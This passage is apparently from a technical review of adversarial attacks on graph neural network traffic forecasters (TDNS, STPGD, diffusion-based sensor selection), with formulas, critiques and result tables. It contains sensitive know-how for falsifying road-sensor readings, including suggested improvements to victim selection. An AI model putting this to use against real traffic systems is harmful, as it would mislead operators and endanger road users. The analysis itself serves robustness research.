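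For an ordinary knapsack, this greedy rule works well when each item is small compared with the budget. The best possible selection exceeds the greedy one by at most the value of the first item that did not fit. This guarantee requires the value of a selection to equal the sum of its items' values. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does if the victims are far enough apart not to affect the same forecasts, but their algorithm does not enforce any spacing.

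The value given to each sensor, $\hat{\phi}_i$, is also questionable. It measures how much sensor $i$'s own forecast changes when all sensors are under attack, but an attacker needs to know how much a false reading at sensor $i$ would change the forecasts everywhere. On the five-sensor road, lowering all five readings by 30 mph makes every forecast exactly 30 mph too low. All five sensors then have the same value, even though a false reading at B does over 40% more damage than one at A. The value is a better guide when each sensor's forecast depends mostly on its own reading.

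In the experiments, each sensor used up an amount of the attack budget equal to its degree. This favours sensors with few links, because the attacker can perturb more of them within the budget. Calculating degree also requires knowledge of the graph, although Zhu and colleagues classify the method as black-box and present its independence from the graph as an advantage. Zhang's overview of earlier attacks lists it as white-box, which does not fit either, since the method never uses the model's parameters.

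#### Results in Los Angeles and Hong Kong

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on one week of data from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and one month of data from 179 roads in Hong Kong. The forecasting models, which included STGCN, T-GCN and A3T-GCN, predicted speeds five minutes ahead. T-GCN combines graph layers with a recurrent network, and A3T-GCN adds an attention layer, which computes how much weight to give different parts of the input. The attacker could report any speed from zero to one and a half times the true speed, so traffic moving at 60 km/h could appear to be stopped or moving at 90 km/h.

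They also trained each model with three methods that randomly remove information. Dropout removes rows of the input data, DropNode removes sensors and DropEdge removes links, each with a probability of 30%. A model trained this way should learn to depend less on any one sensor or link. The table shows the average change in the forecasts across the whole network, in km/h as reported, for a budget of 50.

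| City and forecaster | Ordinary training | Dropout | DropNode | DropEdge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, STGCN | 5.46 | 5.65 | 6.86 | 11.60 |
| Los Angeles, T-GCN | 4.36 | 3.43 | 3.49 | 2.79 |
| Los Angeles, A3T-GCN | 12.74 | 3.07 | 18.59 | 6.18 |
| Hong Kong, STGCN | 23.34 | 11.89 | 14.53 | 25.84 |
| Hong Kong, T-GCN | 12.21 | 12.34 | 11.63 | 11.43 |
| Hong Kong, A3T-GCN | 32.86 | 41.77 | 11.44 | 91.77 |

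The Los Angeles figures may be in miles per hour rather than km/h, because the original recordings use miles per hour and the average speed that Zhu and colleagues give, 58 km/h, would be slow for freeways. Percentage changes don't depend on the unit. With ordinary training, the attack changed forecasts by 8 to 23% in Los Angeles and by 24 to 70% in Hong Kong.

For T-GCN in Los Angeles, the average change of 4.36 is smaller than the model's ordinary root mean square error of 5.61. In Hong Kong, the changes were two to seven times the ordinary error, though the same budget allowed the attack to perturb many more sensors there. Increasing the budget from 20 to 200 did more damage in both cities, with diminishing returns. The chosen sensors were spread across the whole network. The method beat all eight alternatives in Los Angeles, but in Hong Kong a greedy rule based on PageRank did slightly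 better on two of the three forecasters.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their recommendation of dropout, which they say improves robustness while accuracy remains high. Dropout reduced the damage from their own attack in only three of six cases. In the most striking of these, A3T-GCN in Los Angeles, the damage fell by three quarters, but the model's error on true readings rose from 6.43 to 16.02. The model was harder to mislead because it had become a poor forecaster. DropEdge nearly tripled the damage to the same model in Hong Kong. The forecasts there changed by an average of 92 km/h, twice the city's average speed, so many of them must have been negative or absurdly high, and an operator would have noticed at once.

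They also advise keeping the graph secret, updating the model often (since the attack depends on repeated queries), and giving the most influential sensors extra physical protection and consistency checks. Zhu and colleagues published the journal version in 2023, with tests on four cities instead of two.

### Removing links, and selection by attention

An attacker with access to the forecaster's graph could remove links instead of changing the readings. *AdverSparse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2022) searches for the most damaging links to remove from Graph WaveNet. Trying every combination is again impossible, so the method gives each link a removal score that can take any value. It alternates between adjusting the scores to increase the forecast loss and rounding them to decide which links to remove, with a limit on the number of removals.

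Removing 10% of the links, or about 236 on PEMS-BAY, raised the MAE by only 2.6 to 4.5%, depending on the dataset and how far ahead the forecast was. Removing the same number at random raised it by 0.8 to 2.0%. Missing links do much less harm than false readings because the forecaster only loses some true information. It still has each sensor's own history and the connections that Graph WaveNet has learned from the data. Ran, Liu and colleagues, in *Ants* (2024), extended this kind of attack to the choice of time steps. Their method tests a few link changes at each step, measures how much the loss rises, and concentrates on the steps where it rises most.

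*STAA* (2023) uses an attention mechanism to choose victim sensors. It argues that earlier attacks that estimated gradients to choose sensors neglect how traffic data change over time, and it reports larger forecast errors for the same attack budget. Attention weights depend on the current readings, so a ranking based on them can change with the traffic, unlike a ranking from the road map. The weights show how much of each sensor's information the model takes in, but the damage also depends on what the later layers do with that information, so a large weight doesn't prove that a sensor is a good target.

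## How do gradients pick a new set of sensors at each moment?

Time-dependent node saliency (TDNS), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, ranks sensors by how strongly the forecast loss responds to their readings. That response depends on the current traffic, so the ranking can change during the day. Computing the gradients requires the forecaster's parameters but not the future traffic, so TDNS is a grey-box method. TDNS only chooses the victim sensors, and a version of PGD restricted to those sensors then computes the false readings.

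### Filling in what the attacker cannot yet see

TDNS first estimates the latest readings. To attack the forecast issued at 8:00, it uses the trained forecaster to predict the 8:00 readings from those up to 7:55. Liu and colleagues explain this step by noting that operators update their models as new data come in. A more practical benefit is that the attacker can start computing five minutes early. This loses little accuracy, because Graph WaveNet's error five minutes ahead on PEMS-BAY is only about 0.95 mph and the other 11 readings from each sensor are real.

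To make the surrogate label, which stands in for the future traffic, TDNS runs the forecaster on the estimated input and adds a small random number to every forecast:

$$\tilde{Y} = f_\theta(X_{t-11}, \dots, X_{t-1}, \tilde{X}_t;\, W) + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim U(-\varepsilon/10,\ \varepsilon/10).$$

$\tilde{X}_t$ holds the estimated readings, and $U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise is at most 0.05 in either direction, or about 4 mph if the speed scale runs from 0 to 80 mph. Liu and colleagues add this noise to make the attack directions more diverse.

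Their general formula also allows other functions in place of the forecaster, such as the sine or the hyperbolic tangent. These would make odd labels for speeds on a scale from 0 to 1, because a fast reading of 0.8 would become 0.72 with the sine or 0.66 with the hyperbolic tangent, while slow readings would hardly change.

### From gradients to a list of victims

TDNS next runs PGD on all the sensors at once to push the forecasts away from the surrogate label. Liu and colleagues use five steps of 0.1 for the attack itself, just enough to reach the bound of 0.5. They don't give a separate number of steps for the ranking stage.

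The gradient of the loss then has one number per reading, or 3,900 numbers on PEMS-BAY. A positive number means that raising the reading slightly would raise the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it slightly would. The published formula is unclear about where to take this gradient, because it evaluates the loss at the original readings but differentiates with respect to the perturbed ones. The gradient is presumably taken at the perturbed readings, since the text describes PGD as updating the loss.

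TDNS averages the gradients over a batch of $\gamma = 64$ examples, each with its own hour of readings:

$$g = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial X'_j}.$$

It then sets the negative values to zero with ReLU and takes the Euclidean norm of each sensor's 12 remaining numbers:

$$M_i = \|\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{12} \max(0,\, g_{i,\tau})^2}.$$

TDNS picks the $k$ sensors with the highest scores $M_i$ as victims, where $k$ is the sensor budget $\eta$. On PEMS-BAY, it picks 32 sensors.

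A white-box attacker can follow the same procedure with true values in place of the estimates, and a black-box attacker can run it on a surrogate model. In their black-box tests, Liu and colleagues used STAWnet, an attention-based forecaster, as the surrogate to attack Graph WaveNet.

### Why a few backward passes can replace a search

Neural network software computes gradients with a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the inputs, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. One backward pass usually takes only a few times as long as one forecast, however many inputs there are.

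On the five-sensor road from earlier, measuring the total error that each sensor can cause would take five forward runs, each with a different sensor perturbed. A single backward pass replaces them. It starts with a weight of 1 on every forecast, since all five errors count equally, and passes the weights back through the two averaging layers.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the forecasts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
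| One layer back | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| Two layers back, at the readings | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Times a 30 mph false reading | 24.2 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

The last row matches the total errors from the forward runs, and a single pass produced all five.

Knowing each sensor's effect does not by itself solve the problem of choosing 32 sensors together. Gradients turn that problem into a simple ranking because they approximate the forecaster by a linear function. If the attacker changes reading $\tau$ of sensor $i$ by $u_{i,\tau}$, the loss becomes approximately

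$$L(X + u) \approx L(X) + \sum_i \sum_\tau g_{i,\tau}\, u_{i,\tau}.$$

Each reading has its own term, so the attacker does best with an FGSM step, which moves every reading by the full $\varepsilon$. Sensor $i$ then adds $\varepsilon \sum_\tau |g_{i,\tau}|$ to the loss, regardless of the other sensors, because no term involves two sensors. The best set of 32 is therefore the 32 sensors with the highest sums.

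With five PGD steps and a final gradient, the ranking takes six backward passes and a few extra forecasts.

The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 allows changes of about 40 mph. The PGD steps help because they let TDNS measure the gradient at falsified readings instead of true ones. But PGD falsifies the readings of all 325 sensors during the ranking, while the real attack falsifies only 32, so a sensor that ranks high may matter less when most readings are true. The diffusion attack has the same mismatch.

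### Why the ranking changes with traffic

On the five-sensor road, the layers only average, so the weights in the table are the same at midnight as at rush hour. Real forecasting models contain nonlinear functions, whose slopes depend on their inputs.

Suppose one unit in a network computes $\max(0,\ 50 - \text{speed})$ for a sensor, which measures how far the speed has fallen below 50 mph. At 65 mph, the unit outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if the reading changes to 64 or 66, so the gradient through the unit is zero. At 40 mph, during rush hour, each 1 mph change in the reading changes the output by 1. The sensor may then rise in the ranking even though the road map and the model haven't changed.

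Graph WaveNet has a smoother version of this switch. Its temporal layers multiply each signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 given by the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gate's slope is 0.25 when it is half open ($z = 0$) and 0.018 when it is almost fully open ($z = 4$). A sensor that acts through $z$ therefore has about 14 times as much influence on the gate when it is half open.

A gradient can miss the effect of a large change in a reading. In the example with the 50 mph threshold, a false reading of 30 mph in free-flowing traffic would raise the unit's output from 0 to 20, but the gradient at the true speed of 65 mph is zero. TDNS can detect this effect only if the PGD steps happen to push the reading below 50 mph.

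Liu and colleagues write that a sensor's saliency may vary with time, but they do not report how much. They could have counted, for instance, how many of the 32 victims change between the morning peak and midday. Without such a count, it is hard to tell how much TDNS's choices differ in practice from a fixed list of sensors.

### The cost of dropping negative gradients

TDNS has several further weaknesses that follow from its formulas and that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. Only experiments could show how much each one matters on real traffic.

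The most obvious weakness comes from the ReLU. The table below shows four hypothetical sensors with three readings each. The attacker can falsify the readings of two sensors ($k = 2$).

| Sensor | Gradients of its three readings | TDNS score | Euclidean norm without ReLU | Sum of absolute gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
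| C | −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.1, 0, 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| **Chosen** | | B and D | C and A | C and A |

TDNS gives C the lowest possible score, although C has the most influence on the loss. All of C's gradients are negative, so an attacker would raise the loss by lowering C's readings. In the linear approximation with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, falsifying C and A raises the loss by about $0.5 \times (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.0$, compared with 0.55 for B and D.

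The attack that follows TDNS can raise or lower readings, but the ranking drops negative gradients and so ignores the effect of lowering them. Dropping them would make sense for an attacker who could only raise readings, and B and D would then be the best pair. Liu and colleagues use ReLU to make the score non-negative, but the score is a norm, which is never negative anyway.

TDNS discards sensors with negative gradients, but on a freeway these may be the more useful ones to perturb. Lowering a reading from 65 mph to 25 mph looks like a traffic jam, while raising it by the same amount gives 105 mph, which an operator could easily reject as a fault. Lower readings usually lead to lower forecasts. When a forecast is already below the surrogate label, lowering it further raises the loss, so the sensors that could be used to fake a jam have negative gradients.

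The choice of norm matters too, though less. Under the linear approximation, the sum of absolute gradients is the right measure because $\varepsilon$ limits each reading separately. The Euclidean norm would be right if $\varepsilon$ limited the combined size of all 12 changes at a sensor. It favours sensors whose influence is concentrated in a few readings. For example, a sensor with one gradient of 0.6 and eleven zeros has a Euclidean norm of 0.6, while a sensor with twelve gradients of 0.1 has a norm of only 0.35. But the second sensor can raise the loss twice as much, because its gradients add up to 1.2.

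Zhang uses a saliency score without ReLU:

$$\bar{g}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial X_i}\right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a calibration set, a sample of traffic data set aside for this purpose. The score counts positive and negative gradients equally, so in the example it would choose C and A. It also produces one fixed ranking for all traffic conditions, where TDNS tries to follow the traffic.

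### How random noise can decide the ranking

If the surrogate label were the model's own forecast for the same input, the forecast error would be zero. With squared error as the loss, every gradient would also be zero. With MAE, the gradient is undefined at that point, and software usually returns zero. With zero gradients, PGD would never leave its starting point, and all 325 sensors would have a score of 0.

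The noise gets the attack moving, but it also decides which way the attack goes. With MAE as the loss, the gradient for a reading $x$ at the start of the PGD run is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(\delta_m)\, \frac{\partial \hat{y}_m}{\partial x},$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is one of the $n$ forecasts and $\delta_m$ is the noise added to it. Each sign is the result of a coin toss. If a reading affects 12 forecasts equally, the 12 signs partly cancel out. Their sum is typically about 3.5 in size instead of 12, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

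Further PGD steps make the gradient larger, but its sign still depends on chance. Suppose that raising a sensor's readings raises 12 forecasts, and that the noise leaves seven of them above their labels and five below. The first step pushes all 12 up. Once they have risen by more than the noise, all 12 are above their labels, so their contributions to the gradient add up and the sensor gets a high score. If the noise had left five above and seven below, PGD would have pushed the forecasts down instead. The gradient would be about as large but negative, and ReLU would set the sensor's score to zero.

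Two runs of TDNS on identical traffic can therefore choose different sensors to perturb. To show that the sensor ranking depends on the traffic, researchers would have to show that it changes more between two moments than between two runs at the same moment.

An attacker who is still waiting for the 8:00 readings has only estimates of them, so the surrogate label and the forecast in the loss use the same inputs. The published formula marks the latest readings as estimates in the forecast but does not mark the readings in the label that way. If the inputs did differ, the forecast and the label would differ even without noise, and that difference could also give the gradient a direction.

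The choice of sensors would depend less on chance if the label had a definite direction. The Spatially Focused Attack aims for the opposite traffic state, and Zhang's main attack steers the forecasts towards an invented traffic jam. On a free-flowing road, both push all the forecasts down, so one sensor's effects on neighbouring forecasts are less likely to cancel out. White-box attackers do not have this problem, because they know whether each forecast is too high or too low.

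### One set of victims per batch

As written, the TDNS formula averages the gradients over the whole batch before computing the scores, so all 64 examples share the same victim sensors, even though the method's name and notation suggest a separate ranking for every moment.

If the batches run in time order, the 64 forecasts in a batch span five and a quarter hours. The attack would then use the same victim sensors for the morning peak and the quieter hours around it. The choice of victims for the first forecast would also depend on readings from up to five and a quarter hours later, which no attacker could have at the time. If the batches are in random order, the victims for a Monday morning may depend on traffic from a Sunday night. An attacker on a live system would have to rank the sensors from the current hour alone, or average over past hours.

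Averaging before taking the norm can also give important sensors low scores. If a sensor has a gradient of +0.5 in half of the examples and −0.5 in the other half, its average is zero. TDNS would then rank it below a sensor with a gradient of +0.1 in every example, even though it has a stronger influence each time. Gradients may well change sign often, because TDNS adds separate random noise to every forecast. Zhang's score avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging.

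Liu and colleagues tested batch sizes from 8 to 128. The attack's strength was fairly stable but fell when the batch was too large, and they suggest that averaging may smooth the gradients too much. This fits the idea that averaging hides useful sensors. The smallest batch still combined eight examples, so the test does not show how well TDNS would work with a separate ranking for each moment.

Ranking the sensors separately at each moment would create a difficulty because the method falsifies all 12 of a victim's readings from the past hour. If a sensor first becomes a victim at 8:00, the attacker has to change its readings from 7:05 to 7:55, which the forecaster has already received. An attacker who can rewrite the stored data could do that, but one who controls only the sensors could falsify only new readings and would need almost an hour to replace all 12. By then, TDNS might have selected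 other sensors.

Frequent changes also increase the number of sensors the attacker must be able to reach, because the budget of 32 applies to each moment. If the attacker switched eight of the 32 targets every five minutes, they could need access to as many as 128 different sensors within an hour.

### Overlap between victims

Like any method that ranks sensors individually, TDNS can pick the wrong set when the combined effect of several sensors differs from the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a forecaster never predicts a speed below zero, and the true speed is 60 mph on two stretches of road. Sensors P and Q could each lower the forecast for the first stretch by 40 mph, and sensor R could lower the forecast for the second by 30 mph. A ranking by individual effect selects P and Q, but together they can lower that forecast by only 60 mph. P and R would cause a total error of 70 mph.

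Neighbouring sensors tend to have similar traffic, so they may well get high scores at the same time. Their effects also overlap most, but TDNS has no rule that spreads the victim sensors out.

Ma and Ding (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied attacks on models that classify the nodes of a graph. They showed that gradients are related to an importance score similar to PageRank, which let them rank nodes without access to the model. Attacking the top-ranked nodes greatly increased the loss but did not significantly increase the share of misclassified nodes. Each additional attacked node had less effect than the one before, and correcting the score for this with a greedy procedure significantly raised the misclassification rate. The result does not carry over directly to traffic forecasting, where there are no classes to get wrong and the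 loss itself measures the damage. But it shows that the nodes that rank highest individually can be a poor set to attack together.

A greedy version of TDNS could choose one sensor, falsify its readings, recompute the gradients and then choose the next. At six backward passes per choice, choosing 32 victim sensors would take 192 passes. That is far more than TDNS uses now, but still few compared with the diffusion attack's 60,000 or so queries.

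Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, took a related approach when they needed victims for training a more robust forecaster. Their neural network selects sensors one at a time, and each choice depends on earlier ones:

$$p(\omega_1, \dots, \omega_\eta) = \prod_{k=1}^{\eta} p(\omega_k \mid \omega_1, \dots, \omega_{k-1}),$$

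where $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th sensor it selects, and every probability also depends on the current readings. In principle, such a network can learn to avoid a sensor whose effect overlaps with that of an earlier choice. Its memory is limited, however. At each step it receives a summary of the whole road network and a description of the last sensor it chose, and a rule stops it from choosing any sensor twice. During training, the network earns a reward when its sensors cause a higher loss than the ones TDNS would choose.

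Even a set of sensors without overlap may not suit the false readings that the attacker later computes for it. *GAIM* (2024), which proposes an attack on node classifiers, criticises most earlier attacks on node features for relying on rules of thumb or for choosing the nodes separately from the false data. TDNS also makes these choices separately. It picks the sensors first, and its second stage cannot replace a sensor that turns out to do little damage.

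## How are the false readings computed, and how far do forecasts degrade?

After TDNS picks the victim sensors, the restricted version of PGD computes their false readings. Liu and colleagues call this version spatiotemporal projected gradient descent (STPGD). When it falsified the readings of 10% of the sensors, Graph WaveNet's hour-ahead error on PEMS-BAY roughly tripled.

### Five steps to a false reading

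Write $x_{i,\tau}$ for reading $\tau$ of sensor $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 for a victim sensor and 0 for any other. One step of STPGD is

$$x^{(k+1)}_{i,\tau} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)}_{i,\tau} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s_i\, g^{(k)}_{i,\tau}\big)\Big), \qquad g^{(k)}_{i,\tau} = \frac{\partial L\big(f_\theta(X^{(k)}),\, \tilde{Y}\big)}{\partial x^{(k)}_{i,\tau}},$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the surrogate label. At sensors outside the victim set, the sign is zero and the readings stay as they are. A victim's reading moves by the full $\alpha$ even if its gradient is tiny, because the sign function discards the gradient's size.

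Liu and colleagues don't give the top speed on their scale. If it is 80 mph, the 2022 settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$) make each of the five steps 8 mph and the bound 40 mph. The table follows a true reading of 68 mph, or 0.85 on the scale.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient at every step (scaled) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
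| The same reading in mph | 68 | 60 | 52 | 44 | 36 | 28 |
| Positive gradient at step 1, then negative (mph) | 68 | 76 | 68 | 60 | 52 | 44 |

Five steps of 0.1 cannot exceed the bound of 0.5, so clipping has no effect at these settings. A reading changes by the full 40 mph only if all five steps go the same way. If one step goes the other way, the final change is 24 mph.

More PGD steps would probably increase the forecast error within the same bound. When Zhang attacked a five-sensor corridor on METR-LA, the error rose with the number of steps until it levelled off at 20 to 40.

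The grey-box attack runs these steps with an estimate in place of the latest reading, then adds the computed change to the real reading. If the estimate for 8:00 was 66 mph, the computed change is −40 mph and the sensor measures 68 mph, the false reading is 28 mph.

### The momentum version

STMIM replaces the current gradient with a running total, as in the momentum method of Dong and colleagues. The 2022 paper doesn't write the formula out, but restricting the momentum method to the victims gives

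$$h^{(k+1)} = \mu\, h^{(k)} + \frac{s \cdot g^{(k)}}{\|s \cdot g^{(k)}\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h^{(k+1)})\big).$$

Here $s \cdot g^{(k)}$ is the table of gradients with every entry outside the victim set at zero, and $h$ starts at zero.

Suppose one reading has normalised gradients of +0.5, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 over the five steps. STPGD moves the reading up once and down four times, changing it by −24 mph in total. STMIM with $\mu = 1$ follows the running total of the gradients, which is 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because this total stays positive, STMIM moves the reading up at every step, for a total change of +40 mph.

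Dong and colleagues added momentum to steady the direction of the attack and keep it from getting stuck at poor local maxima. The surrogate label may weaken this benefit, because its random noise largely determines the first gradient and the normalisation gives that gradient as much weight as any later one. In the 2022 results, neither version was consistently more damaging. STPGD, the version without momentum, did more damage to Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, and STMIM, the version with it, did more on METR-LA and against three other forecasters.

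### Is the change imperceptible?

The changes that Liu and colleagues call imperceptible are easy to notice when converted to road speeds. A drop from 68 to 28 mph looks like a traffic jam, and the attack can produce such drops at 32 sensors at once. If traffic is already crawling at 20 mph, the same 40 mph reduction gives a reading of −20 mph, because the published formula limits how far a false reading can be from the true one but doesn't keep it within the range of possible speeds.

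The sequence of readings can also look odd. Each of a victim's 12 readings has its own gradient, so one can fall to 28 mph and the next, five minutes later, can rise to 108 mph. An operator could detect many of these values by comparing each new reading with Graph WaveNet's previous forecast. The model's average error five minutes ahead on PEMS-BAY is about 1 mph, so the gap would be some 40 times the usual size when the falsification began.

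STPGD also computes false readings separately for each forecast. The 7:30 reading, for example, is part of the input to 12 forecasts, issued from 7:30 to 8:25, and the attack computes a new false value for it each time. A sensor reports its 7:30 speed only once, so an attacker would have to rewrite the stored value before every forecast to reproduce the published attack.

In their 2023 follow-up, which keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, Liu and colleagues call adversarial perturbations "small, yet perceptible". Perturbations of that size are perceptible, but they are not small. In Zhang's example of a false slowdown that could pass for the start of ordinary congestion, readings drop from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which is a change of only 0.13 on a scale with a top speed of 80 mph.

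### Damage to Graph WaveNet

Liu and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet on the first 70% of each recording, used the next 10% for validation, and attacked its forecasts for the final 20%. The attack was grey-box, and the attacker could falsify readings from 10% of the sensors. The table gives the errors in hour-ahead forecasts, in mph.

| Dataset and attack | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Clean RMSE | Attacked RMSE | "Local" MAE |
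|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY, STPGD | 1.975 | 6.133 | 4.022 | 10.672 | 5.165 |
| PEMS-BAY, STMIM | 1.975 | 5.671 | 4.022 | 10.134 | 4.701 |
| METR-LA, STPGD | 6.350 | 7.719 | 11.842 | 13.669 | 2.653 |
| METR-LA, STMIM | 6.350 | 7.938 | 11.842 | 13.859 | 2.885 |

On PEMS-BAY, STPGD pushed the MAE to more than twice the historical average's 2.88 mph.

#### What "67.8% degradation" means

The 67.8% in the abstract of the 2022 paper is the rise in error as a share of the attacked error. As a share of the clean error, the rise is $(6.133 - 1.975)/1.975 = 211\%$. In general, a published figure $p$ equals a rise of $p/(1-p)$ over the clean error. The published measure can never reach 100%, and it compresses large differences. An error ten times the clean level counts as 90%, and one a hundred times the clean level counts as 99%. For METR-LA, the gap between the two measures is small, with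 a rise of about 20% by the published measure and 25% of the clean error.

In the same paper, the attack on MTGNN, another forecaster, caused a degradation of 87% by the same measure, which is more than the 67.8%.

#### "Global" and "local" error

Global error is the attacked forecast's distance from the true traffic, and local error is its distance from the clean forecast. Suppose the true speed is 60 mph and the clean forecast was 63, an error of 3 mph. If the attack lowers the forecast to 53, the local error is 10 mph but the global error is 7, only 4 more than the clean forecast's error. If the attack raises the forecast to 73, the local error is also 10 mph and the global error is 13, a rise of 10. The rise in global error can never exceed the local error.

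On PEMS-BAY, STPGD shifted the forecasts by 5.2 mph on average and raised their error by 4.2 mph, so most of the shift was away from the actual speeds. On METR-LA, STMIM shifted them by 2.9 mph and raised their error by only 1.6 mph.

The unusually high clean error on METR-LA makes this second result hard to interpret. If that error comes from missing readings recorded as zeros, a false jam would bring some forecasts closer to those zeros and hide part of the damage. A rise of 1.6 mph would also be 45% of the 3.53 mph clean error that Wu and colleagues reported, instead of 25% of the higher one. But the local error, which doesn't use the true speeds, is also much smaller on METR-LA, so the attack did move the forecasts less there.

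### How much the attacker's access matters

For PEMS-BAY, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with more and with less access. The table gives hour-ahead MAE under STPGD.

| Access | Clean (mph) | Attacked (mph) | Rise (mph) | Rise over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 2.029 | 6.471 | 4.44 | 219% |
| Grey-box | 1.975 | 6.133 | 4.16 | 211% |
| Black-box | 1.977 | 4.564 | 2.59 | 131% |

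The white-box clean error differs because Liu and colleagues retrained the forecaster for that test. A white-box attacker knows the future traffic, but that knowledge added only about 0.3 mph to the forecast error, so using the surrogate label, despite its randomness, reduces the total damage only slightly. This fits the earlier point that pushing an accurate forecast far in either direction usually makes it worse.

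Not having the model weakens the attack more. The black-box attack, computed on STAWnet and applied to Graph WaveNet, caused 62% of the grey-box damage, but still raised the error well above the historical average. This result comes from a single pair of models, and the pair is fairly favourable to the attacker. STAWnet is short for "spatial-temporal attention WaveNet", so the surrogate and the target share a basic design.

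### Damage by forecast horizon

Liu and colleagues also measured the grey-box attack at six horizons on PEMS-BAY.

| Minutes ahead | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Rise (mph) | Published degradation | Rise over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.95 | 3.00 | 75.9% | 316% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 4.29 | 3.16 | 73.5% | 278% |
| 15 | 1.27 | 3.60 | 2.33 | 64.6% | 183% |
| 30 | 1.62 | 4.66 | 3.05 | 65.4% | 189% |
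| 45 | 1.89 | 5.29 | 3.41 | 64.3% | 180% |
| 60 | 1.98 | 6.13 | 4.16 | 67.8% | 211% |

They conclude that the attack gets weaker as the horizon gets longer, and suggest that future traffic becomes harder to estimate. But in mph, the attack does more damage at an hour than at five minutes. The percentage increase in error falls only because the clean error doubles over the same range. The dip at 15 minutes has no obvious cause and may be chance.

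#### Where the damage falls

The published averages contain a clue about whether the damage reaches beyond the victims. Let $v$ be the share of sensors that are victims, here 32 out of 325. For a given RMSE, a small group of sensors can contribute only so much to the MAE:

$$\text{victims' contribution to local MAE} \le \sqrt{v}\;\times\;\text{local RMSE}, \qquad \sqrt{32/325} = 0.314.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when all the change falls on the victims and is the same size for each.

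Five minutes ahead, the local RMSE is 10.61 mph, so the victims can account for up to 3.33 mph of local MAE. The actual local MAE is 3.24 mph, so the whole change could lie in the victims' own forecasts. Those forecasts would then be off by an average of 33 mph, and the model would be doing little more than repeating the false readings.

An hour ahead, the local RMSE is 9.70 mph, and the victim sensors can account for at most 3.04 mph of the total change of 5.16 mph. At least 2.1 mph, or 41%, must therefore come from sensors the attacker never touched. At 30 minutes, the minimum is 32%. These figures are much better evidence of spreading than the worst-case neighbour in the paper's opening illustration, because they cover the whole network and the whole test period. A larger share at the longer horizon also makes sense, because a jam at one sensor is little help in predicting speeds a few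 miles away five minutes later, but more help in predicting speeds there an hour later.

### More sensors and larger changes

Liu and colleagues varied the sensor budget from 0 to 40% of the network and found that TDNS had the largest advantage over other selection rules when the budget was small. In their 2023 follow-up, a 20% budget raised the MAE of an undefended Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 1.78 to 7.82 mph, averaged over five runs. This increase of 6.0 mph compares with 4.2 mph for half as many sensors in the 2022 study. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models separately, but it suggests diminishing returns from perturbing more sensors, as Zhu and colleagues also found for the diffusion attack.

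In the follow-up, the attacked MAE had a standard deviation of 0.74 mph over the five runs. The dip at 15 minutes in the table above is about that size, and the white-box attacker's 0.3 mph advantage is smaller. The 2022 attack tables include no measure of spread, so small differences in them deserve little weight.

The same attack degrades forecasts of traffic flow as well as speed. On the PeMS-D4 flow data, it raised the MAE from 22.4 to 106.2 vehicles per five minutes, an increase of 374%.

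The effect of $\varepsilon$ is less clear. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.9 and kept the other settings at their defaults, the attacked RMSE on PEMS-BAY rose and then fell slightly. They suggest that the clip operation reduces the variety of the false readings.

This explanation seems inconsistent with their settings. Clipping has the most effect when $\varepsilon$ is small and none when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or more, because five steps of 0.1 can change a reading by at most 0.5. If the step size stayed at 0.1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.9 allowed no larger changes than an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

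The noise in the surrogate label, which has a range of $\pm\varepsilon/10$, does keep growing, from about ±4 mph at 0.5 to ±7 mph at 0.9. Forecasts then have to move further before they all lie on the same side of their labels, so more of the five steps may pull in conflicting directions. Either this or chance could produce a slight fall.

Zhang ran most tests of this kind of attack for 30 steps. The error on the attacked corridor rose with $\varepsilon$, then levelled off once the forecasts there were about as wrong as the attack could make them.

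### Other forecasters

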